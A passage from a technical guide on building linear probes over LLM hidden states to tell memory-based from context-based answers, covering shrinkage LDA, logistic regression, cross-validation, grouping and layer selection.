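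Σ is diagonal here, so the correction only rescales each coordinate. Correlations between coordinates can matter more. For example, suppose that δ = (1, 0) and that both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with prompt length. The mean difference uses only the first coordinate and reaches an AUROC of 0.76. The discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8) and reaches 0.88. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it would be useless alone, but subtracting it removes noise that it shares with the first. A large weight in an LDA probe therefore doesn't imply that the coordinate's average differs between memory and context answers.

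### What breaks with thousands of dimensions

The researcher has to estimate Σ. The usual method subtracts the class mean from each hidden state, multiplies every pair of coordinates in the result, sums each pair's products over all n examples, and divides by n − 2. In thousands of dimensions, this estimate can be poor or unusable.

Suppose d is 4,096 and the training set has 2,000 examples, about as many as Tighidet and colleagues had per model after balancing. The 2,000 differences from the class averages span at most 1,998 dimensions. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 2,098 directions, so the matrix is *singular*, meaning it has no inverse.

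The estimated δ almost always has a component in those directions. A probe along that component gives every memory example in the training set one score and every context example a different score, which makes Fisher's criterion infinite. The same would happen with shuffled labels, because when there are fewer examples than dimensions, some linear probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly. A training AUROC of 1.0 is therefore no evidence that a probe can detect whether the model answers from memory or from context.

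Having more examples than dimensions makes the matrix invertible but not necessarily accurate. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the Marchenko–Pastur law. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix (the variances along its principal axes) spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². With 20,000 examples and d = 3,072, n/d is about 6.5 and the range is 0.37 to 1.94. Inversion turns these values into 2.70 and 0.52, so two directions that deserve equal weight can get weights that differ by a factor of five. The directions whose variance the sample underestimates get too much weight. The AttriWiki data of Brink and colleagues would have nearly the same problem, with 27,244 examples for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

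The worst case is a training set with about as many examples as dimensions. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, simulated two Gaussian classes in 200 dimensions, where the lowest possible error rate was about 6.7%. The table gives the error rates on new examples. The simulation for the 200-example row had somewhat stronger correlations between coordinates than those for the other rows.

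| Training examples | Plain LDA | LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 15.3% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| 200 | 44.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| 500 | 14.2% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 8.2% | 10.1% |

Plain LDA did far worse with 200 examples than with 50. The standard software discards directions whose estimated variance is zero, which protects the probe when examples are scarce. At 200 examples, almost no direction has an estimated variance of exactly zero, but many have one close to zero, and inverting the covariance matrix gives those directions enormous weights. If a plain LDA probe's performance collapses as the number of examples n approaches the hidden-state dimension d, this effect is probably the cause, and the hidden states may still encode the distinction between memory and context.

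### Ridge shrinkage

The simplest repair adds a constant λ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

A direction with estimated variance e then gets a multiplier of 1/(e + λ) instead of 1/e, so no multiplier can exceed 1/λ. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along the mean difference. As λ approaches zero, w approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided Σ is invertible. Changing the amount of ridge shrinkage moves the probe continuously between these two directions.

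*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures λ in units of τ, the average of the diagonal entries of Σ. Raw values are not comparable across models, since τ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The procedure is:

1. Compute δ, Σ and τ from the training examples.
2. For each λ on a grid from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, solve the linear equations (Σ + λI)w = δ. This is faster and more stable than computing the inverse.
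3. Keep the λ with the highest AUROC on labelled examples that played no part in the fitting and do not belong to the final test set.

In the two-dimensional example with δ = (1, 1), τ is 2.125, and the family looks like this:

| λ | w, scaled so that its first entry is 1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 16) | 0.93 |
| τ | (1, 2.6) | 0.86 |
| 10τ | (1, 1.2) | 0.77 |
| unlimited | (1, 1) | 0.75 |

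Shrinkage does harm here only because the example assumes Σ is known exactly. With an estimated Σ, some shrinkage usually helps. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted the family for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using fewer examples than dimensions. In all six cases, the best probes had λ near τ, and their AUROC on new examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. (For steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its hidden states, values of λ further toward the mean difference worked better.) These results are for truthfulness and sentiment, but they suggest starting a search for λ on knowledge-source data around τ.

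### Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage

The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the amount of shrinkage from the training data, so it needs no grid and no validation examples. Bhandari and colleagues set out the version that the Python library scikit-learn uses:

1. Within each class, subtract the class average from every hidden state and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in that class. Call the result u.
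2. Average the products uuᵀ over the class to get its correlation matrix R.
3. Compute D = ‖R − I‖²/d, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. D measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, in which all correlations are zero.
4. Estimate how much of that distance is sampling noise: V = (the average of ‖u‖⁴ − ‖R‖²)/(dn), where n is the size of the class.
5. Set α to V/D, or to 1 if V is larger than D, and replace R with (1 − α)R + αI.
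6. Undo the scaling from step 1, and average the matrices of the two classes in proportion to their sizes.

If most of the apparent correlation could be noise, α is near 1 and the method discards it. With plenty of data, α is near 0.

In scikit-learn, `LinearDiscriminantAnalysis(solver="lsqr", shrinkage="auto")` fits the probe with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The default solver, `"svd"`, does not support shrinkage, so the default settings give plain LDA. Replacing `"auto"` with a number between 0 and 1 fixes the amount of shrinkage. It also skips the rescaling in step 1 and shrinks toward equal variance in all directions. This is equivalent to the ridge family with a different parameter, and `shrinkage=0.5` corresponds to λ = τ. Full shrinkage gives the mean difference when set by a fixed number, but with Ledoit–Wolf it gives a *diagonal* LDA, which divides each coordinate's difference by its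 variance and ignores all correlations.

Ledoit–Wolf picks the α that should bring the estimated covariance matrix closest to the true one, but a different α may better separate answers from memory and answers from context. If validation examples are available, trying a grid of α values as well takes little extra work.

Another way to handle many dimensions is to fit the probe only on the directions in which hidden states vary most, but this can discard the signal. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, which probes for hallucinations, the mean difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. On the question set TruthfulQA, probes that used the five highest-variance directions had an average AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.925 for probes that used the top 100.

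### Mean difference, LDA and logistic regression

If the hidden states of each class spread equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and LDA gives the same direction as the difference between the class means. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the LDA direction. Outside these conditions, the methods can find different directions.

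| | Mean difference | LDA with shrinkage | Penalized logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates from data | two averages | two averages and Σ | d weights and a bias |
| Main setting | none | amount of shrinkage | strength of the penalty |
| Computation | about nd steps | about nd² + d³ steps | about nd steps per iteration |
| Main weakness | ignores noise and correlations | relies on a shared Σ | sensitive to the penalty when data are few |

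For the AttriWiki data from Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference takes roughly 0.1 billion steps and LDA roughly 500 billion. Logistic regression would take about 60 billion for 500 iterations, and the same again for each penalty the researcher tries. All of these are small compared with the computation needed to run the language model on the prompts. The covariance matrix takes up 134 megabytes in double precision, and a program can build it in batches if the hidden states do not fit in memory.

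When the training classes are linearly separable, as they usually are with fewer examples than dimensions, logistic regression with little or no penalty drifts toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The few examples nearest the boundary determine that direction, whereas LDA uses every example to estimate the class means and covariance. The penalty limits this drift and can matter as much as the choice of method. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, strengthening it from scikit-learn's default (C = 1) to C = 0.001 raised the average AUROC of logistic regression on instruction-tuned models from 0.935 to 0.957. LDA may therefore beat logistic regression at the default setting only because the penalty was not tuned.

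Logistic regression does not assume Gaussian classes, but it is not necessarily more accurate than LDA when the classes are not Gaussian. With 200 training examples drawn from heavy-tailed distributions, Shen and Dong found an error of 13.5% for LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and 16.2% for logistic regression. When one class had four times the variance of the other, both did badly (23.5% and 25.9%), while a simple classifier that estimates each class's variance separately made almost no errors. The linear methods did worse because the information separating the classes was in their spread, which a linear score cannot fully use.

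The covariance correction also makes a probe more specific to its training data, because Σ describes which directions were noisy in those prompts, and other directions may be noisy in new ones. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the correction only when they tested a probe on the dataset it was trained on, and used the plain mean difference on all others. Bhandari and colleagues got mixed results when they trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. For one model, the mean difference scored 0.672 and LDA 0.595. For another, LDA scored 0.558 and the mean difference did not differ significantly from chance. It seems sensible to test both on any new kind of prompt.

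### How much of the signal is in the mean difference?

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* gives the most detailed comparison of the three methods on hidden states. It covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. The models read correct and hallucinated responses from the datasets, and the probes used the hidden state at the last token. The AUROCs are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset, at the best layer for each.

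| Probe for hallucination | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
| Linear probe after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

The "Fisher" column in one of the paper's tables, which averages 0.834, gives results for the raw mean difference without the covariance correction, not LDA. LDA's average is 0.086 higher.

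Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best logistic regression. The paper concludes that most of this gap came from the difficulty of estimating Σ, and suggests non-Gaussian hidden states as one reason for the remaining 0.032. Statistical tests did reject a Gaussian shape for both classes in all nine cases, but with thousands of examples such tests reject even slight departures. Tuning the shrinkage λ might also have closed more of the gap, since the logistic regression penalty was the best value in a sweep, while the Ledoit–Wolf formula set λ without reference to the AUROC.

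The paper also offers evidence that the two classes share a covariance matrix, as LDA assumes. The 20 largest eigenvalues of one class's covariance matrix correlated with those of the other at 0.96 or higher. This is weak evidence because any two lists of numbers sorted from large to small tend to correlate, and two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors.

The drop to 0.499 follows almost entirely from arithmetic. To remove the mean difference, the researchers subtract from each hidden state its component along δ. The two class averages differed only along δ, so afterwards they coincide, and every linear score has the same average in both classes. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues showing that when the class averages are equal, the best linear probe under any of the usual training losses returns a constant, whatever property the labels describe.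 Small deviations from 0.5 can still occur, because δ is estimated from a finite sample and because two distributions with the same average can differ in shape.

So the other dimensions can still be useful. In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself, but letting the probe subtract it from the first raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. The same kind of noise removal, across thousands of dimensions, probably explains the gap between 0.834 and 0.952. The result also doesn't rule out non-linear signals. If context answers scored −1 and +1 equally often along some direction and memory answers scored 0, the averages would be equal, but a probe that measured distance from zero would separate them perfectly.

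The measured directions were also specific to their data. Mean differences from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for those from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a direction derived from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model wrote itself. A knowledge-source probe fitted on supplied answers could fail in the same way, so if it will be used on generated answers, its training examples should come from the model's own generation.

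### When shrinkage hardly matters

Bhandari and colleagues tested the covariance explanation with far more data. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They appended the label "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to tell whether that label was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each label, so a probe could gain nothing from an answer's style or length, or from the label alone.

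The training sets had 643,000 examples for Gemma-2-2b and about 1.22 million for the other two models. The test AUROCs on trivia questions were:

| Model | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, all examples | LDA, all examples, tuned shrinkage | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | – | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.759 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

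More data raised LDA's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05. With all the data, shrinkage made almost no difference, and the Ledoit–Wolf formula gave an α below 0.0001. But increasing α to 1, which discards all correlations, lowered the validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

The neural network still beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10. If inaccurate covariance estimates were the only reason LDA falls short of more flexible probes, a million examples should have closed the gap. However, the examples all come from 20,000 questions, so they are not independent, and the effective sample is much smaller than a million for anything that varies by question. Even so, tuning the shrinkage on new validation questions would have revealed a serious covariance problem.

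### Why the two studies differ

Sample size explains why shrinkage mattered in one study but not the other. The probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* had 0.8 to 4.5 training examples per dimension with five-fold cross-validation, while Bhandari and colleagues' probes had 280 to 600.

It may also explain part of the disagreement about neural networks. The network that did no better than logistic regression was trained on at most 16,000 examples, which may be too few to learn a non-linear pattern in 4,000 dimensions. Its result therefore does not rule out such a pattern.

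The labels are probably just as important. A hidden state might have one coordinate for the answer's correctness (+1 or −1) and another for the appended word (+1 for "True", −1 for "False"). The word matches the answer's correctness at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so δ is zero and a linear probe is at chance. A neural network probe can multiply the two coordinates and separate the classes perfectly. LDA scored above chance, so the language models must have computed some of the match themselves and encoded it linearly. The neural network probe may have computed the rest, which Bhandari and colleagues say they cannot yet exclude.

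The tasks and model sizes differ too. Judging a supplied response may be easier than judging one's own answer, and larger models may represent truth more linearly than models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. To measure how much sample size and labels each contribute, one could train the same neural network on 20,000 of the trivia examples, and then on ordinary "correct" and "incorrect" labels at the same token.

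The limited evidence favors linear probes for detecting knowledge source. Brink and colleagues' neural network barely improved on their linear probe and did worse on decoy passages. But whether an answer came from context depends partly on whether it matches the passage, much as the trivia labels depend on whether a word matches an answer. A linear probe could miss this match if the model has not yet computed it at the chosen layer.

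### Choosing a method by sample size

The table assumes d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B. For other models, the ratio n/d is a better guide than the number of examples. The table's boundaries are rough judgments based on the results above.

| Training examples | n/d | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 200 | below 0.05 | Compare the mean difference with shrinkage LDA, and repeat with different random samples |
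| 200 to 4,000 | 0.05 to 1 | Ridge LDA with λ tuned around τ, and logistic regression with a strong penalty |
| 4,000 to 40,000 | 1 to 10 | The same two methods; avoid plain LDA, especially near n = d |
| 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 to 100 | Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage should be enough |
| Over 400,000 | above 100 | Plain LDA is adequate; add a small neural network to look for non-linear signal |

The evidence for the smallest samples comes from text classification. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) trained classifiers on 2 to 10 examples per class, using vectors from three text-embedding models. Only one of these models was built from a generative language model, and its vectors have 4,096 dimensions. On those vectors, shrinkage LDA was more accurate than tuned logistic regression in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 points. It also beat a rule that assigns each text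 to the nearest class average, which is equivalent to using the mean difference when there are two classes. On one of the other models, the nearest-average rule won every time. A generative model's hidden states are more like the 4,096-dimensional vectors, but many of Qu's tasks had dozens of classes that all contributed to the covariance estimate, whereas a two-class probe with 10 examples per class has only 20 examples to estimate it from.

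With so few examples, the Ledoit–Wolf formula works better on both classes pooled together, after subtracting each class's average from its examples. The scikit-learn version applies the formula to each class separately, which fails when a class has only two examples.

In n/d, n is best taken as the number of independent facts rather than rows. A dataset of 500 facts with 20 paraphrases each has 10,000 rows, which describe variation in wording fairly well, but it has only 500 facts from which to estimate how hidden states vary between subjects. The advice for 500 examples is therefore safer.

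## Splitting the data and choosing the token and layer

A Fisher discriminant scores better on the examples it was fitted to than on new ones, and with thousands of dimensions the difference can be very large. Trying many tokens, layers and amounts of shrinkage and reporting the best result inflates the score further, because the best setting scores well partly by chance. A researcher can avoid both biases by deciding in advance which examples to use for fitting the probe, which for choosing the settings and which for the final test.

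### How well a probe scores when there is no signal

Suppose the hidden states have 50 dimensions, the training set has 100 examples per class, and both classes follow the same Gaussian distribution. The true difference between the class means, δ, is zero, but the sample means will still differ. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the estimated difference has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 in each dimension, so its expected squared length is 50 × 0.02 = 1. Inverting the estimated covariance matrix inflates this by an average factor of (n − 2)/(n − d − 3) = 198/147, where n is the total number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. The estimate of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the classes, is therefore about 1.35 on average, although the true value is 0.

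For the discriminant, w·δ and wᵀΣw both equal this squared distance, so the AUROC formula from the two-dimensional example gives Φ(√(1.35/2)) = 0.79 on the training data. The same probe would score 0.5 on new examples. The plain mean difference would also reach about 0.76 on its own training data.

The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Dimensions | Examples per class | Training AUROC with no signal |
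|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 13,500 | 0.73 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.58 |

The fourth row is close to the size of the AttriWiki set for Llama-3.1-8B. Plain LDA would score about 0.73 on those examples even with shuffled labels.

Even when there is a real signal, the training score overstates how well any probe could do on new examples. If the best possible AUROC in the first setting were 0.76, plain LDA would score about 0.88 in training and only about 0.67 on new examples. The fitted probe scores below 0.76 on new examples because its direction is partly noise.

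*Representational models*, a paper on comparing patterns of brain activity, describes the same bias and a way to remove it. Errors in the estimated averages are squared and summed, so they always raise the expected distance. Estimating δ separately on two independent halves of the data and computing δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂ makes the errors as likely to lower the result as to raise it. This gives a fair measure of class separation if the estimate of Σ is good.

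### Four jobs for labelled examples

| Job | What the examples determine | Can they do another job as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | δ and Σ | Yes, through cross-validation |
| Selection | Token, layer and shrinkage λ | Yes, through cross-validation |
| Calibration | The threshold, or the map from scores to probabilities | Yes, with scores from probes fitted without them |
| Testing | Nothing | No |

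The term "calibration set" can also mean the examples used to fit the direction, so it helps to check how each set was used before comparing two results.

With plenty of data, a fixed split is simplest. Brink and colleagues trained on 64% of AttriWiki, validated on 16% and tested on 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was roughly 17,400, 4,400 and 5,400 examples. Choosing a threshold as well would require a fourth part. With only a few hundred facts, each part would be too small to be much use, so cross-validation is better.

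### Nested cross-validation

In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into folds, fits a probe on all but one fold, scores the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been scored. This works if the layer and λ are already fixed. If the researcher uses the same scores to choose them, the best score is biased upward. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by choosing the layer and λ in an inner loop that uses only the training folds.

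Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a clear version of the procedure. They predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Their probe was logistic regression and the inner loop chose only its penalty, but the steps carry over to LDA:

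1. Divide the facts into five folds, with all examples of one fact in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside. For every layer and every λ, fit the probe on three of the other four folds and compute the AUROC on the fourth. Do this four times and average.
3. Take the layer and λ with the highest average, and refit on all four folds.
4. Score the fold from step 2 with this probe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other folds.

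With 32 layers and seven values of λ, step 2 takes 896 fits per outer fold, or 4,480 in total. Fits that differ only in λ can share one decomposition of Σ into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so step 2 needs only 640 decompositions, and each fit then takes little compute.

Mehrafarin and Konstas pooled the scores from all five folds into a single AUROC. Pooling is riskier for LDA, because each fold may use a different layer and λ, and raw scores wᵀh from different probes may not have the same zero point or scale. Computing the AUROC separately for each fold and averaging the five values avoids this problem.

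Everything estimated from data, including the averages and standard deviations that rescale each coordinate, should be estimated inside the loop, using only training data. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, followed this rule with a probe that predicted whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco chose the layer and penalty by cross-validation within the training part, refitted the probe, and scored the test part once. The average AUROC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. This interval reflects variation between splits of the same tasks, so the uncertainty about new tasks is larger.

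The selected layer was 30 in 16 of the 50 splits, 29 in 13 and 33 in 8. The 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure of selecting and fitting, not any single probe. To get a probe for use, the researcher runs the selection once more on all the development data and fits a probe at the chosen token and layer.

Scores from outside the training folds can also be used for calibration. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) fitted their final probe on all their examples but set its threshold using these out-of-fold scores. With LDA, scores from different folds first need to be put on a common scale. The researcher still needs examples not used for fitting or calibration to measure the threshold's error rate.

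### Which examples have to stay together

Splitting the data randomly by row gives a fair test only if the rows are independent, which they rarely are in knowledge-source datasets. For example, Nintendo may appear in 20 paraphrases, with three false cities, and both with and without a passage. If some of these rows are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can score well by recognizing Nintendo rather than detecting whether the model answers from memory or from context.

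*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looks for signs that a model has memorized a text, such as the MIT software license, by comparing it with an altered version as a control. A probe trained to separate one memorized text from its control reached 1.000 accuracy on every model just by learning the words. The researchers therefore trained the probe on all but one of the texts and tested it on the one left out.

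Leakage can also lower a score. When two versions of a prompt are nearly identical but have opposite labels, a probe that has memorized one version will get the other wrong. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports below-chance accuracy after splitting such pairs between the training and test sets. A researcher who sees such a score might wrongly conclude that the layer holds no information.

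Grouping sometimes makes little difference. Goel and colleagues trained probes to detect a planted error in an earlier step of an arithmetic problem. Keeping all versions of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 compared with an ordinary split. But the AUROCs were above 0.99 either way, so leakage could not have raised them much. Grouping takes almost no extra work, so there is no good reason to skip it.

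Stricter grouping supports a broader claim:

| Keep on one side of the split | What a good test score then covers |
|---|---|
| Both versions of a pair, and all paraphrases of a fact | New facts, possibly about familiar entities |
| All questions about one entity or article | New entities |
| All facts with the same relation, such as "located in" | New kinds of question |

The last rule is preferable if the probe is meant for open-ended use, but its results are harder to interpret when some relations have many more facts than others. In the ParaRel data of Tighidet and colleagues, holding out the geographic relations removes most of the training facts, so a low score there could be due to the smaller training set, poor transfer, or both.

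If "Kyoto" is usually a memory answer in training, a probe that recognizes Kyoto will have an advantage on test facts with the same answer. Grouping by both subject and answer can put most of the dataset in one group, because Nintendo shares the answer Kyoto with other subjects, which share other answers with still more subjects. Splitting by subject first and then dropping test facts whose answers also occur in training is easier.

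The inner folds should follow the same grouping rule as the outer ones. If the test set contains new relations but the inner folds mix relations freely, the inner loop will choose the λ that works best on familiar relations. That λ is probably too small for new relations, because a smaller λ means a stronger covariance correction, which ties the probe more closely to its training prompts.

### Which token to read

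| Position | Available before the answer? | What the state can reveal about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Yes | The word the model is about to produce |
| First generated token | No, but only one token is out | The first word or part of a word, and whether it occurred in the prompt |
| Last token of the answer entity | No | The full name, and whether it occurred in the prompt |

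Only a probe on the last prompt token lets a system intervene before the model has written anything, for example by searching for another document. It also saves compute because it needs no generation. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) used this position to detect whether a model can recall a fact, and reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 on three models. That is a different task from detecting whether an answer comes from memory or context, but the result shows that the model's state can hold a good deal of information about recall before the answer begins.

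A probe at the last prompt token predicts the source of an answer the model hasn't generated yet. This matters little if the model always picks its most probable next token, because the prompt then determines the answer. If the model samples at random, the same prompt can produce "Kyoto" on one run and "Osaka" on the next. The hidden state at the last prompt token is identical in both runs but the labels differ, so the probe can't classify both correctly.

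In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet and colleagues could predict the source even earlier, from the state at the false object in the first sentence, before the model had read the question. The model has not yet used either source to answer at that point, so the probe must be relying on something that makes one outcome more likely, such as how familiar the subject is or how absurd the statement sounds.

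Leakage may explain part of the higher score that Brink and colleagues got at the last token of the name. Only the context passages contain the name, and the model can match the full name against the passage more reliably than the first syllable alone. Using the last token also requires finding where the name ends. Brink and colleagues searched for a known name, but a monitor reading free text would have to recognize names itself.

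A simple check is to fit the same probe to the token's *embedding*, the vector the model looks up for a token before the first layer, which contains no information about the rest of the prompt. At an answer token, the embedding's AUROC shows how well the word alone predicts the source. At the last prompt token, the AUROC should be exactly 0.5 if every prompt ends with the same token, as chat formats normally ensure. Goel and colleagues got 0.500 for all their models. ParaRel prompts end in different words, such as "in" or "by", so the check would show whether the final word predicts the source.

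A probe that reads one token may miss information held at other tokens, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation of their detector. The usual alternative is to average the hidden states over all tokens. Goel and colleagues tried both, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.005. Averaging over the prompt has a drawback for detecting knowledge source, because the average includes the passage's tokens, and passages in the two classes may differ in ways unrelated to whether the model uses them.

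The probe should use the same token position in training and in deployment, because a direction fitted at the end of the prompt may not distinguish memory from context at the end of an answer.

### The layer sweep

One pass through the language model produces an example's hidden states at every layer, so testing all layers requires no additional passes. Storing one token's hidden states at all layers for the 27,244 AttriWiki examples takes about 7 gigabytes in half precision. The researcher then fits and cross-validates a probe at each layer and plots AUROC against depth.

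Probes for related properties give similar curves. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that, for 12 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC rises through the early layers, levels off in the middle-to-late ones, and falls slightly at the output. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, Aijaz and colleagues' probe for known facts peaked at layer 16, Goel and colleagues' last-token probe for planted errors at layer 15, and the hallucination probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* at layers 12 to 14. Zhao and colleagues' knowledge-source probes peaked at layer 16 of Llama3-8B. The middle of the network is therefore a sensible place to start.

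When a probe performs about equally well across layers, the exact location of the peak means little. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the best layer for Qwen2.5-3B was 22 in one analysis and 26 in another, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.995. Such a small difference can't support a claim that the model "decides" at layer 22. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36, so the peak at layer 30 is not evidence that the middle layers work less well.

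Reporting the highest test score in the sweep inflates the result. On a test set with 100 examples per class, the AUROC of a probe with no signal varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.041. If the scores of the 32 layers varied independently, the best would be about 0.58 on average, and the best of 96 combinations of layer and token would be about 0.60. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the real inflation is smaller. The inflation is larger when the test set is small or the AUROC jumps sharply from one layer to the next, as it did in Yen's study.

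The solution is to choose the layer without using the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping each pair in the same fold, and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. It compares layers using the mean difference because that is fast to compute. LDA also corrects for correlated noise, so this shortcut may miss layers where LDA would do well but the mean difference does poorly. A compromise is to use the mean difference to discard clearly bad layers and run LDA on the rest.

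Fisher's criterion J could also rank the layers directly. *LLM Router* (2026), which uses hidden states to decide which language model should get a question, compared several rules for choosing a layer on 18 combinations of models. Choosing the layer with the highest Fisher separability was best or tied for best in 16 of them. But the layers hardly differed, so the choice of rule mattered little. In one typical case, a random layer gave an AUROC of 0.7871, the Fisher rule 0.7902, and the best layer in hindsight 0.7905. For hallucination, where layers differ more, ranking them by the gap between the classes in standard deviations worked less well than cross-validation. Anyone using J should compute it on examples that were not used to fit the probe, for the reasons given at the start of this section.

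### LayerMix: averaging several layers

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* proposes a way to avoid depending on one layer. The method, LayerMix, has four steps:

1. At every layer, compute the five-fold cross-validated AUROC of a logistic regression with a strong penalty (C = 0.001), using only training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest AUROC. They usually form a block, such as layers 17 to 21.
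3. Fit a separate probe at each of these layers on all the training data.
4. For a new example, average the five predicted probabilities.

The paper tested it on the same nine combinations of model and hallucination dataset as before:

| Layers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Five layers with the largest gap between classes | 0.943 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
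| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

LayerMix is more usefully compared with the middle layer, which can be chosen without labels. It improves on that layer by 0.013, and the extra work takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. Its advantage of 0.002 over the best single layer is too small to matter. Repeating the analysis with nested cross-validation shifted the estimates by up to 0.010. Averaging three or ten layers gave 0.952, the same as the best single layer, so most of the benefit seems to come from choosing layers by cross-validation rather than from averaging them. The paper describes folds balanced by class but not grouped by question, although its examples come in pairs.

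Nobody appears to have tried LayerMix with LDA or used it to detect knowledge source. With LDA, the researcher would have to convert each layer's score to a probability or a common scale before averaging. Otherwise, the layer with the largest scores would dominate the average. The combined probe is also harder to interpret because it has five directions in five different spaces. One layer chosen by cross-validation is probably preferable for studying how a model represents the source, but a monitor can use whichever method performs better.

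### Errors in numbering and extraction

Several mistakes at this stage produce plausible numbers and no error message.

- **The list of hidden states starts at the embedding.** In the widely used Hugging Face library, a 32-layer model returns 33 entries, and entry 0 is the embedding. The output of the 16th layer is entry 16, but code that attaches to the layers directly and counts from zero will call it layer 15. Papers should say which numbering they use.
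- **The last entry may be on a different scale.** Yen found that the library version used in that study applied the model's final normalization to the last entry and to no other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average length of the hidden state fell from 393 at entry 27 to 273 at entry 28. This is another reason to set λ as a multiple of τ, and the last point of a layer sweep needs a note.
- **"First generated token" is ambiguous.** The state that produces the first token sits at the last position of the prompt. The state at the first token itself appears one step later, after the model has read its own output. Confusing them turns a probe that reads the answer into one that predicts it, or the reverse.
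- **Padding can take the place of the last token.** Programs often process prompts in batches and fill up the shorter ones with blank tokens. If these come at the end, the final position of a short prompt is a blank.
- **The opening marker can appear twice.** Many models expect a special token at the start of the text. The chat format adds it, and a second processing step may add another. On Mistral-7B, Yen's probe scored 0.534 with the duplicate, which is about chance. Removing it changed both the AUROC and the layer that the selection rule picked.

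## Computing and reading the AUROC

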